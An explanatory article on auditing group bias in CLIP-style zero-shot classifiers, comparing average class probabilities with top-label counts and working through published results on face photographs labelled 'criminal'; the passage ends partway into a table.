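# Measuring group bias in zero-shot classifiers from average class probabilities and from top-label counts

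## How a zero-shot classifier assigns probabilities to labels

A zero-shot classifier sorts inputs into classes that the user names in words at the time of use, without any training on those classes. A user can type "dog", "cat" and "horse", or the names of fifty occupations, and the model will sort photographs among them, whereas an ordinary image classifier has a fixed list of classes that its developers chose before training. The best-known zero-shot classifier is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Much of the research on bias in zero-shot classifiers concerns CLIP and its open-source relatives.

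For each input, the classifier computes a probability for every class on the list and reports the class with the highest one. An auditor can use either output to test whether the model treats demographic groups differently. The auditor can count the reported labels and compare, for example, how often photographs of men and photographs of women are labeled "doctor", or average the probabilities within each group and compare the averages. The two methods can give different answers for the same model and photographs because of how the model computes its probabilities.

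### Two encoders and a cosine

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding of the same size. Because the embeddings are the same size, they can be treated as arrows in the same space. CLIP scales every arrow to length one, so that only its direction matters, and measures how well a picture and a sentence match by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

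The encoders acquire this shared space from images and the captions that accompany them. *Mind the Gap* (2022), a study of the geometry of such spaces, sets out the training objective. A batch of N images and their N captions yields N × N possible pairings, of which N are real and the other N² − N are wrong. Training raises the cosines of the real pairings and lowers those of the wrong ones. Half of the loss amounts to a multiple-choice question about each image: which of the N captions belongs to it? (The other half is the same question about each caption.) For image i, the probability of the right answer is

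exp(x_i · y_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(x_i · y_j / τ)

where x_i is the embedding of the image, y_j is the embedding of the j-th caption, and the loss is the negative logarithm of this fraction, averaged over the batch. The number τ is the temperature. It controls how sharply the fraction favours the best match, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains, and CLIP learns it along with everything else.

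To use the model as a classifier, the user replaces the captions with sentences made by putting each class name into a prompt template such as "a photo of a ...". The text encoder embeds these sentences, and the model compares them with the photograph as it did with the captions, by taking the cosine between the photograph's embedding and each sentence's embedding.

### From cosines to probabilities

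Write c_k for the cosine between the image and the sentence for class k, and s for the logit scale, which is the inverse of the temperature. The product of the two is the logit of class k, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(s c_k) / Σ_j exp(s c_j)

The sum in the denominator runs over every class the user has listed. All the p_k are positive and add up to one. In CLIP the scale s is about 100. *Mind the Gap* gives the final learned temperature as 1/100, and OpenAI capped the scale at 100 during training.

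The large multiplier makes more sense given that the cosines occupy a narrow range. *Modest-Align* (2025), a paper on training vision-language models with less data, reports CLIP's scaled scores for the image-text pairs of four datasets. The scores cluster around 30, which at a scale of 100 is a cosine of about 0.3, so even a picture and its own caption have a cosine far below 1.

Suppose that a photograph of a face goes into the model with a class set of three, "human being", "suspicious person" and "animal", and that the cosines come out at 0.25, 0.24 and 0.22. The arithmetic then runs as follows. (Subtracting 25 from every logit keeps the numbers small and leaves the result unchanged.)

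| Class | Cosine | Logit at scale 100 | exp(logit − 25) | Class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| human being | 0.25 | 25 | 1.000 | 0.71 |
| suspicious person | 0.24 | 24 | 0.368 | 0.26 |
| animal | 0.22 | 22 | 0.050 | 0.04 |

The third column of numbers adds up to 1.418. Dividing each entry by that total gives the last column, whose sum differs from 1 only because of rounding.

The class probabilities depend only on the differences between cosines. The ratio of two class probabilities is exp(s(c_j − c_k)), so at a scale of s = 100, a class whose cosine is higher by 0.01 is 2.7 times as probable as the other, and one whose cosine is higher by 0.03 is 20 times as probable. If all three cosines had been lower by 0.1, the probabilities would have been the same, although the photograph would have matched every sentence worse.

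The model has to divide a total probability of one among the classes it is given, even if none of them fits. The 0.26 is the share that "suspicious person" receives relative to "human being" and "animal", not a 26 percent chance that the person in the photograph is doing something suspicious. With other competing classes or a different scale, the share would be different.

### What the top label leaves out

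Most applications keep only the top-1 label, the class with the highest probability, which in the example is "human being". This label doesn't show which class came second or how far ahead the first class was. It would be the same whether the probabilities were 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 or 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

Keeping only the top label may be harmless for a single photograph, but it can hide a difference between groups. Suppose a second face has cosines of 0.25, 0.21 and 0.20 for the same three classes. Its probabilities are 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01, and its label is again "human being". In an artificial case where every photograph in one group has the first face's probabilities and every photograph in another has the second's, the top-1 rate of "suspicious person" (the share of a group's photographs for which that class has the highest probability) is zero in both groups, so an audit by labels finds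 no gap. The mean class probability of "suspicious person", its average over a group's photographs, is 0.26 in the first group and 0.02 in the second.

Average class probabilities and top-label counts both come from the same probability matrix, which has a row for each photograph and a column for each class. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, computed such matrices for 597 photographs of faces and eight classes, applying the softmax at a scale of 100 to each row. An earlier paper with the same design, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), summarized its matrices as the proportion of photographs in which "human being" was the top class. Either measure takes almost no further computation once the matrix exists, but an auditor who has stored only the labels cannot recover the probabilities.

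### Bias where no label is correct

Many fairness tests define "bias" as unequal error. A face recognition system, for example, is biased in this sense if it recognises one group's faces less reliably than another's. Measuring this bias requires correct labels, which do not exist for a class such as "criminal" because nothing in a face makes its owner a criminal.

Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, met a milder form of the difficulty. Their dataset had nearly 20,000 possible labels, and complete human annotation at that scale is expensive and may carry biases of its own. Measures such as equality of opportunity, which compares how often a model gets the true cases right in each group, require both a prediction and a correct label. The authors turned instead to measures that compare the model's predictions across groups, the simplest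 being P(y | group 1) − P(y | group 2), the difference in how often label y appears. For them this was a way around missing annotations. With "criminal" and a face, no amount of annotation would help, and the comparison between groups is the only one left. (A neutral class like "human being" is a partial exception. It is true of everybody in the photographs, so one can at least score how often the model gets it right.)

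Counting a difference of this kind as a harm, when nobody has lost a job or a loan over it, needs a separate argument. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a distinction that goes back to work by Barocas, Crawford and others in 2017. An allocational harm deprives members of a group of an opportunity or a resource, while a representational harm affects how people see the group, and so its standing in society. Image-tagging systems mostly cause representational harm, and the paper identifies four types of it: treating social groups as natural and fixed, stereotyping them, demeaning them, and erasing them.

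Audits of CLIP have paid particular attention to demeaning labels, whose harm the audit literature also calls denigration harm. A system demeans a group when its output suggests that the group's members deserve less respect than other people. The label need not be an insult in itself. "Gorilla" is an accurate tag for a gorilla, but it became notorious when Google Photos applied it to a picture of Black people, because that comparison has long been used to dehumanise them. Auditors therefore include animal names in their label lists, along with "thief" and "criminal".

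In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) write about systems that generate language. They separate what a system does from the effect this has in the world, and they place the harm in the effect, which is the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy. On that view, a gap between groups in labels or probabilities measures the system's behaviour rather than the harm. The two can still happen at the same time, because in their account an output that reproduces such a hierarchy entrenches it at the moment of generation. Effects on people's beliefs and feelings may come then or later.

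### Demographic parity, for labels and for probabilities

The criterion that fits this situation is demographic parity, which requires a model's output to be statistically independent of group membership. It makes no reference to correct answers. Applied to labels, it demands that for every class k and any two groups a and b

P(top label = k | group a) = P(top label = k | group b)

An audit estimates each side by the top-1 rate of class k in the group, and the difference between the two is the gap in top-1 rate. Applied to probabilities, in the form that researchers most often use, it demands that

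E[p_k | group a] = E[p_k | group b]

where E stands for the expected value. Here the estimate of each side is the mean class probability, and the difference is the gap in mean class probability.

Neither version is specific to CLIP. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, found both in wide use for ordinary yes-or-no classifiers, where a threshold, typically 0.5, converts a probability into a decision. A zero-shot classifier with more than two classes has no such fixed threshold. A class can win with 0.34 if its two rivals have 0.33 each, but lose with 0.49 if one rival has 0.51.

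The same authors argue that both versions let real differences through, and their small examples are easy to check by hand. Give four members of one group a probability of 0.4 and a fifth member 0.9, and give all six members of another group 0.5. Both means are 0.5, so the gap in mean probability is zero, even though four of the five people in the first group score below everybody in the second. The trouble with labels is their dependence on the threshold. Let one group have scores of 0.35 and 0.55 and the other 0.45 and 0.65. A threshold of 0.5 accepts half of each group. A threshold of 0.6 accepts nobody from the first group and half of the second, a gap of 0.5. (The paper prints 0.67, apparently a slip.)

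In *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) use a stricter criterion than equal average probabilities, which they call strong demographic parity. It requires the entire distribution of scores to be the same in every group, which guarantees equal decision rates at any threshold. They treat equality of means as a relaxation that developers adopt because it is easier to impose during training. Average probabilities are a convenient summary, but groups with equal averages may still be treated differently.

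No form of parity can detect a label that is objectionable even when every group receives it equally often. A model that labelled one face in five "criminal" in every group would perfectly satisfy the parity criterion for labels and still be appalling. Katzman and colleagues distinguish approaches that compare distributions between groups from approaches that look for outputs that are objectionable wherever they occur, and "criminal" on a stranger's face is surely one of those outputs. The results should therefore include the rate for each group as well as the gap between groups.

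### Where the practice began

OpenAI published the first audit of this kind in the paper that introduced CLIP. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which reviews the early work, reports that the researchers added non-human and crime-related classes to the list of labels, then used CLIP to classify 10,000 images from FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age. They counted top labels and found that the rates varied with race, gender and age. OpenAI also noted, when discussing an experiment on thresholds, that differences in the distribution of labels can be a sign of bias whatever the top label is.

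The same review summarises a 2021 study by Dehouche, who generated 10,000 synthetic portraits, had CLIP classify them under labels such as "Attractive" and "Unattractive", and correlated the class probabilities with gender and ethnicity. Counting top labels is still common. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025), a paper on removing bias from vision-language models, calculates the difference in top-1 rate between two groups for each of 52 occupations and averages the absolute differences. The paper introduces bias as a difference in accuracy between groups, but its formula does not include the correct occupation. The formula compares how often the model predicts each occupation for each group, which is demographic parity applied to labels.

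## Why average probabilities and top-label counts can disagree

An auditor who counts top labels asks one yes-or-no question about each photograph, which is whether a given class has the highest probability. An average of class probabilities combines the answers to a whole range of such yes-or-no questions. The relation between the two measures is exact and explains how they can disagree.

### The average as a sum over thresholds

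Suppose a model gives the class "criminal" a probability of 0.30 on some photograph. Pick a threshold t between 0 and 1 and check whether the probability exceeds it. It does for every t below 0.30 and for no t above, so the thresholds it exceeds form a stretch of length 0.30, which is the probability itself. In symbols,

p = ∫₀¹ 1[p > t] dt

where 1[p > t] equals 1 if p exceeds t and 0 otherwise. Averaging both sides over all the photographs in a group gives

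mean class probability = ∫₀¹ S(t) dt

where S(t) is the share of the group's photographs on which the class has a probability above t. On a graph, S is a curve that can only fall or stay level as the threshold rises, and the mean class probability is the area under it.

With two classes, a class is the top label when its probability is above 0.5, so its top-1 rate is S(0.5), the height of the curve at one point. Two groups' curves may meet at 0.5 but be far apart elsewhere, or they may differ only in a narrow range around 0.5.

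Each measure still limits the values the other can take. A photograph with the top label "criminal" has a probability of at least 0.5 for that class, and every other photograph has at most 0.5. A group with a mean probability of m therefore has a top-1 rate between 2m − 1 and 2m. A mean of 0.05 keeps the top-1 rate at or below 10 percent, but a mean of 0.40 allows anything from 0 to about 80 percent.

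### Three pairs of groups

The table shows three invented cases with two classes, "criminal" and "human being". The numbers in the first two columns are probabilities of "criminal".

| Group 1 | Group 2 | Top-1 rates of "criminal" | Mean class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.00 | 0% and 0% | 0.40 and 0.05 |
| 0.51 for everybody | 0.49 for everybody | 100% and 0% | 0.51 and 0.49 |
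| 0.30 for everybody | 0.60 for half, 0.00 for half | 0% and 50% | 0.30 and 0.30 |

In the top row, all eight people get the label "human being", so the gap in top-1 rate is zero. Yet the average probability of "criminal" is eight times as high in group 1 as in group 2. The threshold integral shows where the groups differ. In group 1, the curve S stays at 1 up to a threshold of 0.30, drops to 0.75 until 0.40 and to 0.5 until 0.45, and is zero after that. The area is 0.30 + 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.40. The groups differ only at thresholds below 0.45, but the top label depends only on the value of S at 0.5. The zero gap is also fragile. If a change in the prompt raised everyone's probability of "criminal" by 0.06, half of group 1 would get that label and nobody in group 2 would.

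The middle row exaggerates in the other direction. The two groups' curves coincide except between 0.49 and 0.51, but that range contains the threshold that decides the label. At a logit scale of 100, a lead of 0.0004 in cosine turns an even split into 0.51 against 0.49, so a difference between the groups of less than a thousandth in cosine produces a gap of 100 percentage points in top-1 rate. The count still matters if an application displays only labels, because everybody in group 1 is then called a criminal, and a gap of 0.02 in mean class probability describes that poorly. The average shows that the model barely distinguishes the groups and that a slight change of wording might reverse the result.

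In the bottom row, half of group 2 gets the label "criminal" and nobody in group 1 does, but the groups' mean probabilities are equal because the people at 0.00 offset the people at 0.60. An auditor who averaged probabilities instead of counting labels would miss this difference.

### When there are more than two classes

With more than two classes, no fixed probability threshold determines the top label. In a set of K classes, a class with a probability above 1/2 is always the top label, and one with a probability below 1/K never is. With eight classes, whether a class with a probability between 0.125 and 0.5 is the top label depends on how the remaining probability is distributed among the other classes.

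This weakens the link between the two measures considerably. Suppose "criminal" has a probability of 0.30 on every photograph in both groups. In one group the remaining 0.70 goes to "human being", which wins every time. In the other it divides evenly among five harmless classes at 0.14 each, and "criminal" wins every time. The top-1 rates are 0 and 100 percent, although no comparison of the probabilities of "criminal" alone, however refined, could tell the groups apart. (Similar classes that split the vote between them can produce this pattern in practice.)

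### Below the top label: members of Congress

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), a study from OpenAI, gives an example of what top-label counts can miss. The researchers ran CLIP on photographs of members of the US Congress with a list of 300 occupations. They kept every label whose probability passed a threshold, first 4 percent and then 0.5 percent, instead of only the most probable label. An even split among 300 labels would give each a third of a percent, so the thresholds were 12 times and 1.5 times an even share.

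At a threshold of 4 percent, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". At 0.5 percent, "nanny" and "housekeeper" also appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. Someone who looked only at the most probable labels would have concluded that CLIP correctly labelled both the men and the women as politicians.

The test is good evidence that gendered associations exist among low-probability labels, but weak evidence of how large they are. The paper names the labels without giving their rates, and Agarwal and colleagues note that the quality of the labels fell at the lower threshold. A cutoff of 0.5 percent can also magnify a tiny difference, just as the cutoff of one half does with 0.51 and 0.49. If "nanny" had a probability of 0.6 percent on every photograph of a woman and 0.4 percent on every photograph of a man, it would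 pass the threshold for all the women and none of the men, although the mean class probabilities would differ by only 0.002.

The researchers repeated the exercise with the labels that Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial image-recognition services had returned for the same photographs. The gender differences they found depended on the threshold. At 4 percent, CLIP applied "executive" and "military person" only to men. At 0.5 percent, it applied both labels to both sexes, and "suit" and "tie" became the labels that most distinguished men from women. Labels about women's appearance, such as "brown hair" and "blonde", remained uncommon among men.

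### Adding up the gaps without their signs

Since any single threshold can mislead, it is natural to use all of them. The mean does this, but it lets gaps in opposite directions cancel. In the case where everybody in group 1 has 0.30 and group 2 is divided between 0.60 and 0.00, group 1 has the larger share above every threshold up to 0.30, and group 2 has the larger share from there to 0.60. Each stretch contributes an area of 0.15, and the difference in means is 0.15 − 0.15 = 0. Adding the areas without their signs gives the Wasserstein-1 distance,

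W₁ = ∫₀¹ |S₁(t) − S₂(t)| dt

which is 0.30 in this case.

An easier way to picture the distance is to sort each group from lowest to highest probability, pair people of equal rank, and average the absolute differences within the pairs. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) describes it this way, as the average gap across ranks. In the example, the lower half of group 2 is 0.30 below its partners in group 1 and the upper half is 0.30 above, so the average is again 0.30. *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs* (De Angelis and Gray, 2021) proves that this average equals the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. The distance is generally defined as the least total effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other, and the paper shows that pairing by rank achieves this minimum.

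De Angelis and Gray also show when W₁ equals the gap in means. This happens if one group has the higher probability at every rank, because all the differences then have the same sign and taking absolute values doesn't change the size of their average. The other two cases in the table meet this condition, with distances of 0.35 and 0.02. If the curves cross, W₁ is larger than the gap in means. Without the absolute value, the formula gives the "signed" Wasserstein distance of *Comparing Two Samples Through Stochastic Dominance* (2022), which is simply the difference in means and can be zero for two distributions that differ.

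An ordinary distance has no direction, so it does not show which group fares worse. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, therefore split the distance into two parts, one from thresholds that favour one group and one from thresholds that favour the other. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) contains a similar split. The two parts add up to W₁, and their difference is the gap in means.

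### Strong demographic parity

Strong demographic parity requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in every group, which means that the Wasserstein-1 distance between any two groups' distributions is zero. Jiang and colleagues prove that this distance equals the expected gap between the two groups' decision rates when the threshold is drawn at random between 0 and 1. They also show that it equals the expected share of decisions that would change if one group's scores were adjusted as little as possible to match the other group's distribution.

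Han and colleagues add that the gap in decision rates must equal the gap in means at some threshold. This is guaranteed only if the decision-rate curves have no jumps. If everyone in one group scores 0.51 and everyone in the other scores 0.49, the gap in means is 2 points, but the gap in rates is either 0 or 100 points at every threshold.

Strong demographic parity guarantees equal decision rates across groups when each decision compares one score with a threshold that is the same for everybody. It does not guarantee equal top-1 rates when there are more than two classes. In the example where "criminal" has a probability of 0.30 on every photograph, its distribution is identical in both groups, but its top-1 rate is 0 percent in one group and 100 percent in the other. Top-1 rates would be equal if the entire vector of class probabilities had the same distribution in both groups, which is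 a much stronger condition. Even for a single score, exact equality may be too strict. *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) replaces it with a relaxed version, on the ground that absolute fairness is almost never attainable once usefulness also counts.

Results from Han and colleagues suggest that real groups rarely have equal means but different distributions, as in the bottom row of the table, unless someone has trained the model to equalise the means. They trained networks on census data to predict income or employment. In four comparisons by race and gender on two income datasets, an ordinary network's gap in mean probability and its Wasserstein-1 distance agreed to the second decimal of a percentage point. On the employment data they were close, at 6.73 and 7.12 points. When the researchers trained a network on the employment data with a penalty on the gap in means, that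 gap fell to 0.39 points but the distance fell only to 3.30, so the gap in means no longer reflected most of the remaining difference between men and women. The discrepancy was much smaller on the income datasets. These are yes-or-no classifiers working from tables, and image-text models may behave differently, but auditors probably have more reason to distrust equal averages when someone has already corrected the model for bias.

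Correcting a model at one threshold carries a similar risk. Jiang and colleagues tested shifting all the scores in a group by a constant chosen to equalise decision rates at 0.5. On a bank marketing dataset with five age groups, the disparity at that threshold, summed over groups, fell from 0.135 to 0.018, but the average disparity over all thresholds, summed over pairs of groups, rose from 0.61 to 1.057. A constant shift can bring two groups' decision rates together at one threshold while pushing them apart at others. A second dataset showed the same pattern, but both measures improved on the other two. Penalising the Wasserstein-1 distance itself reduced the bank figures to 0.001 and 0.050 but raised the error rate from 9.4 to 11.4 percent.

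Later work also uses the Wasserstein-1 distance for both auditing and training. *RECAST* (2026) uses it to audit scores for disparities that persist across thresholds, and *findr* (2026), a method for credit scoring, includes it as a training penalty. *findr* acknowledges that such a penalty does not guarantee any particular result at a given threshold. For example, if everyone in one group scores 0.51 and everyone in the other scores 0.49, the distance is only 0.02, but a threshold of 0.5 puts the whole first group above it and the whole second group below it.

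### Comparing ranks instead of probabilities

Both the mean and the Wasserstein-1 distance depend on the scale of the scores. Becker and colleagues point out that a firm could exploit this by stretching the scale where groups agree and compressing it where they differ, which would shrink the measured bias without changing anybody's place in the ranking. Their remedy is to draw thresholds from the scores that people actually received instead of spacing them evenly. The resulting measure depends only on ranks. For a zero-shot classifier with two classes, it would stay the same at any logit scale, because a change of scale leaves the order of the photographs intact. (With three or more classes the order can change.)

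The choice of thresholds affects the measured gap. For a logistic regression that predicts high income, the average gap between men and women who actually had high incomes was 0.161 with evenly spaced thresholds and 0.107 with thresholds drawn from the scores.

Ranks, however, don't show how large the differences in probability are. If the groups in the table are of equal size, the measure gives 0.5 for both the top and middle rows, because in each row everybody in group 1 ranks above everybody in group 2. Yet the gap in means is 0.35 in one row and 0.02 in the other. This is a serious loss of information for an auditor who wants to know how strongly a model associates a group with "criminal".

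*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) develops another family of measures that need no threshold, for classifiers that score online comments for toxicity. The comments have correct labels, which an audit of the label "criminal" lacks. One measure, the average equality gap, compares comments that mention a group with other comments of the same true class. It is the probability that a random comment from the first set scores higher than a random comment from the second, minus one half. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero is ideal.

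The pattern in the top row of the table also appeared in a real toxicity classifier. An early version often scored harmless sentences containing the word "homosexual" above toxic sentences without it. In a synthetic test set, the toxic sentence scored higher in only 43 percent of such pairs. After developers worked on the bias, a later version ordered 91 percent of the pairs correctly. But the average equality gap for harmless sentences fell only from 0.50 to 0.45, so a harmless sentence with the word still outscored a harmless sentence without it about 95 percent of the time.

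Borkan and colleagues simulate a case that none of their five measures detects, in which one group's scores have the same means as everyone else's but a wider spread, much as in the bottom row of the table. They leave open whether the wider spread is a problem, since that depends on how the scores are used.

### Averages in small groups

The average has one further advantage, which is statistical. A probability p lies between 0 and 1, so p² is never larger than p. For a group with mean m this gives

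Var(p) = E[p²] − m² ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m)

and m(1 − m) is the variance of a yes-or-no variable with the same mean. The two are equal only if every probability is 0 or 1. One can get such a yes-or-no variable by drawing a label for each photograph at random, using the model's own probabilities. The draw adds noise, and the variance it adds is exactly the average of p(1 − p). Using the probabilities directly avoids it. For the four people with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30, the variance is 0.004, against 0.24 for a yes-or-no variable with the same mean of 0.40.

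A more realistic group might have 50 photographs, with a mean probability of 0.05 for "criminal" and a standard deviation of 0.08. The standard error of the mean, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of photographs, is then about 0.011. For a yes-or-no count with an expected rate of 5 percent, the standard error of the observed rate is about 0.031, more than half the expected rate, and there is an 8 percent chance that the count is zero. The count would need about 370 photographs to match the precision of the average. Even a set of 600 photographs leaves only about 43 in each group when divided by seven racial categories and two genders.

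The inequality compares two measures with the same mean, but a top-1 rate usually has a different mean from the average probability. If "criminal" is never the top label, its top-1 rate is zero in every sample. That rate has no variance, but the auditor can't tell from it how much probability the model gives "criminal". The reduction in variance from averaging probabilities also shrinks as the probabilities move towards 0 and 1, because p(1 − p) then approaches zero. At a high enough logit scale, nearly all the probability goes to the top label, so the average probability and the top-1 rate are almost equal.

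## Running the audit on a set of face photographs

Abeba Birhane and coauthors ran this kind of audit twice on the same photographs, first in *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* in 2023 and then in a larger 2024 study. They wanted to know how a model's biases change when its developers train it on more data. They could compare models with the same architecture but different training sets because OpenCLIP, an open-source project that distributes versions of CLIP, offers them. Some were trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web, and others on the English part of a later collection, LAION-2B, which has 2.32 billion. Both papers describe each step in enough detail for an auditor to copy it, and the 2023 paper gives average probabilities and label counts for Black men and Black women.

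### From photographs to averages

The auditor first chooses the probe images, the photographs the model will run on, and finds a group label for each. Both studies used the 597 neutral-expression portraits in the Chicago Face Database, which psychologists built for research on how people perceive faces. According to the University of Chicago's *Chicago Face Database* page, the first version, in 2014, had photographs of 158 Black and White people. The second, a year later, added 439 photographs and included Asian and Latino people. The people photographed chose their own race and gender from a fixed list.

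The later statistics depend on the size of each group. The papers report 109 Asian, 197 Black, 108 Latin and 183 White people, of whom 307 are women and 290 are men. They also report 57 Asian women, 52 Asian men and 56 Latina women, which leaves 52 Latino men. The other counts follow from the published percentages. A rate of 77.42 percent for Black men fits 72 out of 93, and 41.35 percent for Black women fits 43 out of 104. That leaves 90 White women and 93 White men, which is consistent with all the reported totals.

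The auditor next chooses the class set and the prompt template. Birhane and coauthors took seven classes from OpenAI's own test ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"), added "human being", and put each class into the template "A photo of a/an ...". They concede that other labels or another template could reverse their results, so an auditor should fix both before looking at any results.

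The model's preprocessing function then resizes each photograph, crops it to a central square and rescales the pixel values. The Chicago portraits are 2,444 pixels wide and 1,718 high, so the crop removes about 30 percent of the width. In these portraits the removed area is mostly white background, but in an ordinary photograph it could include someone's arm or part of a second person. The image encoder turns the 597 cropped images into embeddings, and the text encoder does the same for the eight sentences.

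The auditor scales every embedding to length one and multiplies the two sets together. For ViT-L/14, the largest model in the studies, multiplying a 597 × 768 matrix by a 768 × 8 matrix gives a 597 × 8 table of cosines. If the auditor forgets the scaling, which is easy to do, the products will depend on the lengths of the embeddings as well as their directions.

A softmax at a scale of 100 turns the cosines into the probability matrix. It must run along the rows, so that the eight probabilities for each photograph add up to one. Running it down the columns would normalise each class across the photographs instead, so the row sums are worth checking. OpenCLIP's sample code normalises the embeddings, multiplies the cosines by 100 and applies the softmax, in that order.

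The 2023 paper also writes out the formula for a single entry of the matrix, but it puts the 100 in front of the exponentials instead of inside them. There the 100 cancels, which leaves a scale of 1. This must be an error in the text and not in the calculation, because at a scale of 1 a class whose cosine was 0.1 above those of the other seven classes would receive a probability of only 0.14, and the paper reports averages as high as 0.65. The 2024 paper has the correct formula.

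Before averaging anything, the auditor should save the cosines along with the probabilities. A high probability for "a photo of a criminal" means only that the photograph matches that sentence better than the others, while the cosine measures how well it matches the sentence itself. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* uses the cosines this way, showing four Black people whose cosines with that sentence were higher in the LAION-2B model than in the LAION-400M model and passed 0.28, the cutoff above which LAION's curators accepted a caption as matching its image. The comparison is loose because the curators applied the cutoff to cosines from a different model, OpenAI's ViT-B/32, and two models' cosines need not be on the same scale. Saving the embeddings too lets the auditor add a class later without running the image encoder again, and for 597 photographs they take up less than two megabytes.

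The last step is to calculate the mean class probability and the top-1 rate for every class in every group. Each result should be labeled with its measure. The 2023 paper distinguishes the two by calling the averages "mean softmax scores". The 2024 paper uses "probability" for both, so readers often have to work out which measure a number refers to.

### "Criminal" in the largest model

The table gives the results for "criminal" in ViT-L/14. The averages and rates come from the 2023 paper, and the counts in brackets are the rates multiplied by the group sizes.

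| Group | Measure | LAION-400M | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | mean class probability | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Black men | top-1 rate | 14.0% (13 of 93) | 77.4% (72 of 93) |
| Black women | mean class probability | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Black women | top-1 rate | 21.2% (22 of 104) | 41.3% (43 of 104) |

For Black women, the mean class probability and the top-1 rate both roughly doubled. For Black men, the mean class probability tripled, while the top-1 rate rose by a factor of five and a half. The paper's abstract describes the association as "quintupling" for Black men, which is true of the top-1 rate but not of the mean class probability.

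In the LAION-400M model, the average probability of "criminal" was the same for Black men and Black women to two decimals, but the label was seven points more common among women. An auditor who counts labels might conclude that the model is more inclined to call Black women criminals. With groups this small, though, the gap could be chance. The standard error of a difference between two rates is

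√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

which for 13 of 93 and 22 of 104 comes to 5.4 percentage points. The observed gap of 7.2 points is 1.3 standard errors, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −3 to +18 points. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up in about one sample in five. The equal averages are uncertain as well. By the variance bound m(1 − m), the standard error of the gap in means is at most 0.059, which leaves room for a real difference of several hundredths in either direction.

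The gap also depends on which checkpoint of the model the auditor downloads. OpenCLIP offers two checkpoints of the LAION-400M model, saved after 31 and 32 passes through the training data, and the 2023 paper used the later one. In 2024, Birhane and colleagues gave a top-1 rate of 12.37 percent for Black men instead of 14.0. That would be 11.5 men out of 93, so the figure is evidently an average over both checkpoints. The earlier checkpoint must then have labelled 10 Black men "criminal", compared with 22 Black women for either checkpoint. Its gap is 10.4 points, which is twice the standard error and would just pass the usual test of significance. Because one more pass through the data can change whether the gap is significant, the gap is weak evidence of a difference between the sexes.

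The LAION-2B model shows a clear gap in the opposite direction. Its top-1 rate is 36 points higher for Black men than for Black women, with a standard error of 6.5 points. The gap in mean class probability is 0.20, with a standard error of at most 0.07.

These standard errors treat the people in each group as a random sample from a larger population. They are right for comparing men with women in one model. To compare two models on one group, the auditor should calculate the change for each photograph and test those changes, because both models classify the same photographs. This requires the full matrices, since the published averages do not show how the two models' results for the same person are related.

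### Where the new labels came from

Any rise in "criminal" must be matched by a fall in other classes. The 2023 paper describes probability moving from "human being" to "criminal", especially for Black people. A heatmap in the 2024 paper gives more detail. Its caption calls the numbers changes in probability, but they are changes in top-1 rates, because they correspond to whole numbers of photographs in every group. The table converts them into numbers of photographs for ViT-L/14.

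| Group | "human being" | "suspicious person" | "criminal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | +1 | −60 | +59 |
| Latino men | +3 | −39 | +36 |
| White men | −2 | −48 | +50 |
| Asian men | +26 | −41 | +15 |
| Black women | −16 | −5 | +21 |
| Latina women | −23 | +3 | +20 |
| White women | −50 | +31 | +19 |
| Asian women | +6 | −10 | +4 |
| All | −55 | −169 | +224 |

The total for "human being" exactly matches the one in the 2023 paper, where the share of photographs with that label falls from 18.6 to 9.4 percent, or from 111 to 56 of the 597.

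Among Black men, the number labelled "human being" rose by one, and almost all the new "criminal" labels replaced "suspicious person". The count for "suspicious person" fell by 60, so at least 60 of the 93 Black men must have had that label in the LAION-400M model. Another 13 were labelled "criminal", so at least 73 of the 93, or 78 percent, already had a demeaning label before the training set grew. The top-1 rate for "criminal" was only 14 percent because another demeaning class often had a higher probability. The average probability of 0.22 gives some hint of this, because it shows that "criminal" received a good deal of probability in a group where it was seldom the top label.

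The label "human being" became less common mainly among women. Fifty fewer White women, 23 fewer Latina women and 16 fewer Black women received it, while 26 more Asian men did. Tracking only "criminal" for Black men and Black women would miss these changes, so an audit should report every column of the matrix for every group.

### Fourteen models

The 2024 study covers 14 models, but only three architectures come in versions trained on each dataset. They are ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, with about 150 million parameters each, and ViT-L/14, with 428 million. (B and L stand for "base" and "large", and the number is the width in pixels of the patches the model cuts an image into.) The next table gives top-1 rates of "criminal" in percent, with the LAION-400M value before the arrow and the LAION-2B value after it.

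| Group | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
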